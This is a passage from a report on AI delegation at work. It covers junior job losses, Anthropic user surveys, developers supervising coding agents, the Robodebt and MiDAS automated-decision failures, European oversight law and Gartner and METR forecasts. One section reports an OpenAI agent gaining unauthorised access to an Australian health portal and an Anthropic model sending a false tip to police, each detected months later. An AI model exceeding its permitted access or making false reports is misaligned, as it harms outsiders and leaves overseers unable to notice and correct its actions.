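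In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records, which don't depend on Anthropic or its customers' impressions. The monthly records ran up to September 2025 and came from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks for people rather than helping people do them. The pattern held when the researchers excluded technology firms, so a slump in that industry is a less likely explanation. Neely notes that the researchers leave open how much of the gap AI caused.

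The records end more than six months before Anthropic launched its scheduled agents for programmers, so continuous AI of that kind can't explain the fall. Junior jobs can disappear even if every use of AI still begins with a request. At one company in the interviews, executives began using AI to query the company's databases themselves instead of asking junior analysts, and decided they could do without the analysts.

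Neely points out that writing and defending such queries is how a junior analyst learns what to question in the results. A law firm in the study worried that its junior lawyers would lose similar training when AI began to draft some of its legal documents. It now has junior and senior lawyers revise the drafts together. This keeps the training but takes some of the senior lawyers' time, so a firm under pressure to cut costs might drop it.

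### Who keeps the saved time

Managers and employees disagree most about what should happen to the time that AI saves. Among the uses of AI whose results interviewees described, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, nearly all by removing tedious work, and 1% gave them more rest.

Some employees therefore hide how much time AI saves them. One executive found that staff wouldn't report the ten hours a week they saved because they wanted to spend them walking their dogs. A private equity manager suspected that some people at companies he had invested in worked only half the day. Two partners at a law firm called in a paralegal to ask how he got such good letters out of AI. He was relieved not to be fired, but he didn't want to share his method.

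The secrecy could slow the move to continuous AI. To automate an expert's work, a company usually needs the expert to write the instructions and judge the results. One employee compared cooperating in such a project to building their own coffin. A standing instruction written without the expert would leave out exceptions that only the expert knows about. Bot Mutiny reports that Wilmers and colleagues, in their study of Anthropic's workforce, suggest that technology employers offer workers shares in the company. Shares would give the expert a reason to help, but perhaps not a strong enough one if her job is at stake.

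Employees also described losing control over how they work. At one company, a supervisor starts each day with an AI-written report on employees' workloads and error rates, and can ask an employee why output dipped in a particular hour. This AI runs continuously, but it reviews people's decisions, and they are accountable to it. An engineering executive said employees now had to make their work understandable to the boss's agent as well as to the boss.

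By definition, workers are free to ignore on-request AI. The five companies that pushed out employees who refused to use AI took that freedom away, even if the AI never started a task. A clerk who must consult the AI on every claim no longer chooses when to ask, although she still formally decides each one.

Studies that interview companies miss people who have lost their jobs. Some of these people took part in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, in which an AI interviewed users around the world in December 2025. An American technical support specialist reported being laid off because the company wanted an AI system instead. An Israeli lawyer who still had work saved time by having AI review contracts, but feared losing the ability to read them unaided. An employer might report only the lawyer's gain in productivity.

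These accounts show that employees lose discretion at some workplaces, but not how often. Payroll records don't help, because someone can keep her job and salary but lose most of her say over the work. Better evidence would require someone independent of the AI company and the employer, such as a union, to question the same workers before and after the change. The interviewer could ask whether they choose the order of their cases, whether they must justify overruling the system, and whether they may refuse to use it.

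### The optimism of heavy delegators

People who delegate the most to Claude are more hopeful than those who delegate less. In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying a random sample of its users for the Economic Index. It linked their answers to as many as 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people. For each person, Anthropic calculated the share of sessions that were "automated", meaning that the person handed over a task with little input ("translate this document") or only asked for adjustments to the result.

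People with a higher automated share were more optimistic about AI's effect on all six aspects of work in the survey: pay, job security, the chance of finding a new job, meaning, autonomy and contact with other people. The link was strongest for pay and finding a new job. People with a higher automated share were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable.

Enthusiasm could explain both the delegation and the optimism. Anthropic tried to allow for this by comparing people who had used Claude for similar lengths of time, assuming that enthusiasts sign up early, and the results hardly changed. But people may also sign up early out of curiosity or because their employer insists. The sample is also unusual. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. People who had already lost their jobs to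 AI may not have reached five sessions because they had little reason to use it.

All these heavy delegators chose which tasks to hand over, at least within a session. A programmer who gives Claude a dull task can spend the saved hour on something better, while the document reviewers' managers wanted to fill the reviewers' saved hours with more documents. The survey is therefore good evidence that many people like delegating their own tasks, but much weaker evidence about how people feel when their employer sets up an agent to take tasks from them.

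Respondents worried more about others losing their jobs than about losing their own. One in ten thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year, and 38% of that group (about 4% of all respondents) gave AI as the reason. More than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing their job. Early-career workers were the most worried about losing their own jobs, and they reported that AI could already do more of their tasks than experienced workers reported for theirs.

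Most respondents (68%) said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated heavily were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic concedes that people can lose skills without noticing, so these answers don't contradict the experimental evidence of lost skill.

### Forty minutes with a coding agent

Software engineers have the most experience of supervising agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers, who thought aloud while using their usual agents on tasks from their own projects for about 40 minutes. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervise. The researchers started from Thomas Sheridan's older account of supervision, in which a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns for next time.

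They ended up with seven stages. For example, a developer fixing faults in how a trading system handles orders (a task one participant brought) plans the repair and starts the agent. She monitors it for a while, then waits. When it finishes, she reviews the code. If something is wrong, she can teach the agent by giving it further instructions, or fix the code by hand. Finally, she updates her "assets", the reusable guidance that saves her from repeating the correction.

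Sheridan's account has no separate stage for waiting. For continuous AI, updating the assets matters most. If a developer saves a correction instead of making it just once, it applies to later tasks too, and she has begun to write a standing instruction. She may save it only to avoid retyping it, long before anyone decides that the agent should start work by itself.

Park and colleagues then applied their seven stages to developers' discussions on Reddit. Besides saving guidance for reuse, these developers put more effort into planning and gave some of the supervision to other agents. Their difficulties, which spanned several stages, were keeping the agent to what they intended, holding it to a standard higher than merely finishing, and continuing to understand what it had built. Understanding is easy to neglect because nothing goes wrong at first. A developer who no longer understands the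 code can still approve it but has lost much of her real authority over it.

The developers probably supervised their agents more closely than usual in the observed sessions, because a researcher was watching and they had to think aloud. Every task also began with a person's request. A developer whose agents run overnight would skip most of the monitoring and waiting, and would review the work in the morning.

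### Where monitoring can replace approval

Whether people can monitor an AI agent instead of approving its actions depends on the field, and senior engineers describe very different conditions. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners in fields including defence, banking, energy and aviation in March and April 2026. The researchers reject the usual "maturity model", in which every organisation goes through the same stages towards more autonomy. They argue that an organisation should match an agent's authority to its safeguards, such as tests, limits on what the agent can reach, and traceable records of what it did, because too much authority is dangerous and too little causes needless delay.

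One interviewee designs driver-assistance systems and aims for a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. To be 95% confident of that rate from road use, a manufacturer would need about 300 million hours without a failure. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, that would take about eight years, and a major software update could mean starting again. People therefore have to establish that such a system is safe before it goes on the road, and later review can only supplement that work.

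An insurer with 1,000 claims a day is in a much easier position. If the AI gets 1% of them wrong, a careful check of two days' claims would find about 20 errors, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. Most of the errors also cost money that the insurer can pay back. Another interviewee said that AI now generates 22% of production code in crew planning for airlines. This field may lie somewhere in between, because planners can often correct a faulty roster before the flight leaves, but only if they notice the fault.

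Bosch and colleagues also spoke to a consultant on underwater vehicles, whose customer wanted a vehicle that would do its whole job at the press of one button. The consultant thought the job first had to be split into 250 parts that engineers could test separately. If that is typical, firms will stop requiring approval for one part of a job at a time, starting with the parts that are easiest to test.

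In one national government ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the policies for it. At a global software services firm, a senior engineer called AI "a genius junior engineer" that needed constant validation. But AI can produce code faster than people can review it, so the firm will need more reviewers, less code or lighter checks.

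## What public inquiries and courts have found about automated decisions

Some of the most detailed accounts of automated decisions that went wrong come from public inquiries and courts, which can make an organisation hand over its emails and legal advice and can question officials under oath. Employers can choose what to tell a survey or an interviewer. Two of these accounts concern people who had claimed benefits, under Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system for unemployment insurance. Both systems ran continuously without needing a language model. They opened a case when two records didn't match and decided it by a preset rule.

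### Half a year's wages spread over a whole year

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers could report pay to the tax office as a single annual total. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the tax figures to look for people who had been paid too much in benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the government's software divided the annual total evenly among the year's fortnights and compared this average with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher, the software treated the difference as undeclared income unless the person proved otherwise.

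Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of A$13,000, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. The software spreads the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and calculates that she earned A$500 in each. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 over the 13 fortnights. A 10% penalty brings the debt to A$2,860, although she owes nothing.

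The sum would have been right for someone with the same pay all year, or for her if her employer had reported the exact dates she worked, because the software averaged pay over whatever period the employer gave. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are especially unlikely among students, since the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

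### The check that disappeared

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that, before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 mismatches between benefit and tax records a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment (overview reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the mismatch, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year, and its savings depended on involving as few staff as possible.

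A mismatch had previously been a reason for an officer to look into a case, but now it was enough to create a debt. The person then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would reply online.

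In the 2015 pilots, about 40% of people made contact. If someone didn't reply, or logged in and only confirmed the annual total, the software averaged their income. By late January 2017 it had created debts this way for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Robodebt was close to level 6 on the ten-level scale, where a person has a limited time to veto a decision. But the only person who could veto the debt was the one who would owe it, and she might not have received the notice if she had moved house since her last claim. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in how the online system calculated debts and notified people of them.

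A manual version of the scheme in 2015 also relied on the tax figures when people didn't reply, so putting officers back into the process would not have been enough. The rule itself was wrong, and automation let the department apply it to far more people. The department also had little financial reason to notice, because each wrongful debt that someone paid counted towards its savings.

### Five years of warnings

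Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. The royal commission's overview describes what they did each time it came up:

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal to cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new law was necessary |
| Early 2017 | The press reported wrong debts, and the Ombudsman, who oversees government administration, investigated | Officials told him that the process had changed since the 2014 advice, which was untrue |
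| During the scheme | Tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging alone proved nothing | The department corrected those cases and kept the rule |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers warned that averaging had no legal basis in a case before the Federal Court | The department chose to recalculate the debt on other evidence instead of defending averaging |
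| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt | The government stopped relying on it in November |

The tribunal cases show why individual appeals may fail to correct an automated system. An appeal can correct one person's file, but the system continues to apply the same instruction to everyone else's. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so others with the same problem couldn't easily learn of them. If the department had appealed, it would have risked a ruling that applied more widely.

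The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 did more harm than no report would have done. He concluded that the rules behind the online system reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years. The royal commission considered that the scheme's unfairness was apparent by early 2017. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) imply that about four-fifths of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews belonged to the phases that began then or later.

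The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later refunded the money and paid A$112 million under a first settlement. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement, with A$475 million in compensation. Services Australia expects payments for individually assessed claims to start in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme stopped using averaging, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

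In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities, and it did not refer the two officials for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence. The class action accused officials of knowingly or recklessly acting unlawfully, but it settled before any court tried that claim.

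The royal commission recommended that departments explain in plain language where they automate decisions, publish the rules for experts to examine and give people a clear way to seek review. It also proposed a body to audit automated systems. The government accepted every recommendation, some only in principle. The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such systems.

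### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, in late 2013. It decided who qualified for benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) quotes a state document describing the system as designed to run "without human intervention".

*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeal ruling, describes how the plaintiffs said MiDAS worked. If a claimant's record conflicted with an employer's, MiDAS sent her a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used. If she didn't answer in time, it could find that she had committed fraud. The plaintiffs also said it sometimes spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, the same error as Robodebt's but over a shorter period. The court assumed these allegations were true only for the purpose of deciding whether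 the case could continue.

The accusation was more serious than in Australia, because fraud requires intent, while an overpayment can be an honest mistake. A mismatch between two records does not show intent. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* show that a fault in importing data often left MiDAS without all the relevant information.

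Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in under two years and that the state found 93% of those it had reviewed by then to be wrong. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the share reversed is only 47.5%. The two figures are compatible because they cover different groups of cases. Robert Charette (2018), in IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives later totals that separate cases by who decided them:

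| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Human involvement may have prevented many false accusations, but the two groups may also have differed from the start, for instance if staff mostly handled cases with fuller records. Even with a person involved, more than two in five findings were wrong. These error rates cover only accusations and exclude the claims that MiDAS handled without alleging fraud, so they don't measure the error rate of the whole system.

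The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). It stopped much more quickly than Australia did, but compensation took about as long. Claimants sued the state in 2015, and the courts spent years on whether they had sued in time and whether they could claim damages. The Michigan Supreme Court settled the second question in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The ACLU of Michigan, which had argued for that result, explains in *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* that people can now usually claim money from the state if its officers violate their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to pay $20 million.

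### A disputed case in which doctors sign the refusals

Officials in Australia and Michigan eventually accepted that software had made the decisions, but the American health insurer UnitedHealth denies that software made its decisions. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the program's estimates in place of doctors' judgement to stop paying for care, and that managers expected staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length.

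No court has decided whether this is true. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026) explains that federal law blocked several of the patients' claims. The patients may still argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict doesn't determine coverage, and the judge left that question for later.

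The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't establish how many of the refusals were wrong, or whether the program caused them, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. The patients allege that people who appealed won more than 90% of the time. Even if they did, that rate may not apply to all refusals, because few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases.

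The judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether it designed the program to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care, and what its internal AI review board did. It doesn't have to disclose the source code. The documents are probably more useful than the code for judging who had real authority, because code can't show whether a doctor who disagreed with an estimate would have been in trouble.

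The answer is still some way off. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the deadlines for deciding whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected patients. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

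### When European law treats a decision as automated

The American case depends on what one company promised in its contracts, but in the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whatever the contract says. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, "solely" would let any company avoid this rule by having an employee click "approve".

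The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed part of that gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It described its method in broad terms, withheld the details as trade secrets and said its customers made the actual decisions.

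In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Had the CJEU ruled otherwise, nobody would have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA, the credit agency, could have said that it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU added that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how the system actually used their data.

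The SCHUFA ruling gives real authority more weight than formal authority, but it sets no threshold for how strongly a score must influence a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the outcome depended heavily on the factual finding about low scores. A court might rule differently on a lender that departed from the score in one case out of five.

The rate of agreement is also ambiguous evidence. Suppose the clerks at two insurers both confirm 99% of the refusals an AI proposes. The clerks at one read each file and find that the AI is nearly always right, while those at the other never open the files. A court that saw only the 99% couldn't distinguish the two insurers. It would need to know how long the clerks spend on each case, whether they face consequences for disagreeing, and how many planted errors they catch. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities (2018) similarly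 require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and warn companies against inventing a token human role.

According to the CJEU, Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody complains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions that rely on a contract or consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. An insurer that could show necessity might therefore let an AI refuse claims, provided that customers could then ask for an employee to intervene. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed wording under which a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

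The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally make significant automated decisions as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. These provisions took effect in February 2026. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so a British insurer can automate claims for water damage more freely than claims for medical treatment.

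The British law also replaces the uncertainty about "solely" with a test, under which a decision is automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, and they could set a strict or a lenient standard. For someone whose claim is refused, the main practical difference from the EU is that she more often has to ask for a person to be involved after the decision, whereas EU law might have required the organisation to involve one before it. Robodebt suggests that this approach is risky, since many people never replied to the letters.

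### Human oversight under the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions depend on whether a person took part, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system. Developers of "high-risk" AI must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

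The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

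The EU AI Act covers fewer decisions than its reputation suggests. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, but the Act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's income averaging, because software that only follows rules written by people generally doesn't count as AI under the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to such software. The list also includes AI used for pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but not AI that handles home insurance claims for water damage.

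Article 14 requires that oversight be possible, which is easier to establish than whether it works. An insurer could give its clerks training, a clear display and a stop button and still find that they catch only 14% of errors, the same share of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment. The Act requires oversight to be "effective" but doesn't specify what share of errors people must catch.

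### Green's objection to oversight duties

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded from the evidence that people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as spotting an algorithm's errors or knowing when to overrule it. He argues that requiring oversight then does harm, because it lets an agency defend a flawed system by pointing to the person overseeing it instead of showing that the system is good enough to use.

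Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before a public body approves the plan. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove people and leave the algorithms running. For the claims desk, his proposal would mean testing how many planted errors the clerks catch before relying on their review.

Robodebt only partly supports this argument. The Ombudsman's report gave the kind of false reassurance about the scheme that Green describes. But the Ombudsman was an institution reviewing a whole system, which is roughly the remedy Green proposes. Both the Ombudsman and cabinet, which had approved the scheme, acted on misleading information. Reviewers of a whole system therefore need powers to obtain documents and must not depend on the agency's own account.

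Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, is more hopeful. He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and argues that institutions should therefore limit their power and check their work, as democracies do with officials. The experiments on supervision partly support this, since people caught more hidden defects after learning which ones they had missed. But the experiments don't show that ordinary agencies would keep giving overseers such feedback for years.

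A legal duty can also be useful when oversight is poor, because people can enforce it. The patients suing UnitedHealth still have a case only because the company had written that clinical staff and physicians would decide. If the company had written in its contracts that software might decide, the patients would have had to prove that the refusals themselves were wrong, probably one at a time.

### Who gets the blame

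In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when oversight fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected in a confusing situation and the pilots had to fly by hand, with little practice at doing so in such conditions.

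The case of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 fits her argument. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Office workers could end up in a similar position, because a clerk's name is on the 400 proposals she approves each day and a programmer's name is on whatever her scheduled agent posts at night.

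In the large public cases, by contrast, the inquiries into Robodebt blamed ministers and senior officials, and the regulator that investigated Knight Capital penalised the firm. This may be because Robodebt had no operator near each decision to blame. It may also be because the investigators could compel evidence about who had designed and approved the system. An employer investigating a mistake on its own claims desk has less reason to trace the causes to senior staff.

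The operator should arguably keep some responsibility. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and a supervisor who risked nothing by looking away might do so more often. A higher penalty would also give the clerk in Huang and colleagues' model more reason to check, but this is fair only if she has the time, information and authority to catch the error. Bovens and Zouridis found that influence moves to the people who design the system, so much of the responsibility should move to them too.

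### How long failures stay hidden

Nobody can correct an AI system's mistake or assign blame for it until someone notices it, which can take months even at AI companies. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal, and the government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

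These delays include both the time taken to notice an action and the time taken to tell those affected. They still contrast with the case of Knight Capital, where staff saw within minutes that something was wrong because the firm's own positions were growing. An action that harms or misleads an outsider may leave no such sign in the company's accounts, in which case the company finds out only if it reads its records or the outsider complains.

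Inquiries and lawsuits can't show how often automated decisions fail, because people start them after something has gone wrong. Failures that affect many people in the same way are also more likely to reach court, because hundreds of thousands of people can share the cost of a lawsuit, while someone with a unique grievance may give up. Official findings may therefore make automation look worse than it is, though they miss errors that nobody discovered.

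An audit body like the one the royal commission proposed could measure the failure rate if it chose automated systems at random and examined a sample of each one's decisions, including those nobody had challenged. It would also need to examine decisions people had made without the software. Michigan's figures show that a system can be wrong in most of its accusations, but without a similar review of the agency's earlier work, they don't show how much worse the system was than the staff it replaced.

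## Forecasts and scenarios of wider automatic decision-making

Nobody has counted how many work decisions AI already makes without a person, so forecasters have no firm baseline. Some still predict percentages by specific dates, while others write scenarios, which work out what would follow from certain assumptions without predicting that those assumptions will hold.

### Gartner's percentages

Gartner (2025), an information technology research and advisory company, predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. It also predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. Both predictions could come true, since one successful project at a large insurer might decide more cases than a hundred abandoned pilots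 would have.

In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 at least 80% of governments would use agents to automate routine decisions. It also predicted that by 2029, 70% of government agencies would require explanations and a human in the loop for automated decisions that affect public services. In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 over half of enterprises would stop paying for assistive AI, such as copilots, and favour software that commits to results.

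| Prediction | Deadline | What someone checking it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Companies cancel over 40% of agent projects | End of 2027 | Which projects count, and whether shrinking one counts as cancelling it |
| Agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions | 2028 | What one decision is, and how many there are in total |
| At least 80% of governments use agents for routine decisions | 2028 | Whether a city council is a government, and whether one small use is enough |
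| 70% of agencies require explanations and a human in the loop | 2029 | Which agencies count, and what the human must do |
| Over half of enterprises stop paying for assistive AI | 2028 | How to treat subscriptions that include both assistants and agents |

The last of these is probably the easiest to check, because companies know what software they pay for. The 80% prediction could come true with little change in practice, since a government that uses one agent to sort parking permit applications might count towards it.

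The 15% prediction is the hardest to check. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims a day, and each requires four choices: how urgent it is, which clerk should handle it, whether the file is complete, and whether to pay. An agent makes the first three choices on every claim. It also settles the 150 smallest claims, which average £100, while clerks settle the other 850, which average £1,840.

| What counts as a decision | The agent's share |
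|---|---|
| Every choice about a claim | 79% |
| Each decision to pay or refuse | 15% |
| Each decision to pay or refuse, weighted by the sum claimed | 1% |

All three figures are for the same desk on the same day. The starting figure of 0% is also odd, because software was granting loans and issuing fines long before 2024, so Gartner must be excluding software that isn't an agent. But Gartner also warns of "agent washing", in which vendors relabel older products as agents, and estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors are genuine. If a vendor relabelled the insurer's old payment rules as an agent, the percentage would rise even though the software hadn't changed.

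Gartner doesn't explain in these announcements how it calculated any of the percentages. It reports a poll and a survey, but neither measured decisions. The poll was of 3,412 webinar attendees, 19% of whom said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, and the survey asked 138 people in government about obstacles and priorities. Gartner also has a commercial interest, because the announcements direct readers to its conferences and client reports. This needn't bias it towards optimism, since managers who fear a failed project have as much reason to buy advice as those who fear missing out.

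Gartner's prediction about a human in the loop may involve less human oversight than the term suggests. Baum and Laux use the term to mean that no decision takes effect without a person's approval. Gartner explains that people would keep authority over exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases, which means that ordinary decisions could take effect without anyone looking at them.

In its April announcement, Gartner expects disruption first in time-sensitive work that needs many approvals. This agrees with the argument from Amdahl's law that waiting for a person becomes the main delay once the machine is fast. In Gartner's forecast, employees would become "agent stewards", who supervise results instead of doing the tasks. The forecast does not specify how many stewards a company would need.

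### What METR's time horizons measure

Forecasters can be more precise about what AI will be able to do than about what organisations will let it decide. Many use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluator METR. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how researchers calculate it. They record how long human experts take to complete various tasks, then estimate how an AI's chance of success changes with that time. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success falls to a chosen level, usually 50%.

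A 27-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds in half of its attempts at tasks that would take a person 27 hours, though it may finish them much faster.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizons METR measures, largely on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If the trend continued for another year, the horizon would grow about tenfold, to nearly seven working weeks.

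These figures allow forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits one she made in January, shortly before she joined METR. Her median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance to the range from about 15 to 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low, because one model had reached about 12 hours, less than three months after another had set the record at five. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

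A time horizon is less useful for deciding when to stop checking an AI's work. A simple version of the curve behind it is:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)**

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Two imaginary AIs with the same horizon can differ greatly on short tasks:

| | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.6 |
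|---|---|---|
| Length of task it completes 50% of the time | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| Length of task it completes 80% of the time | 6.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Failure rate on ten-minute tasks | 0.6% | 4.5% |

A clerk needs about ten minutes for a claim, and checking every claim saves the insurer money only if the AI's error rate is above 1.33%. The insurer would therefore stop checking the first AI and keep checking the second, although both have a 27-hour horizon. Claims also differ from software tasks, so the insurer would have to measure the error rate on its own files.

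Real results don't follow such a smooth curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. An AI can therefore progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, although each is a tenfold increase.

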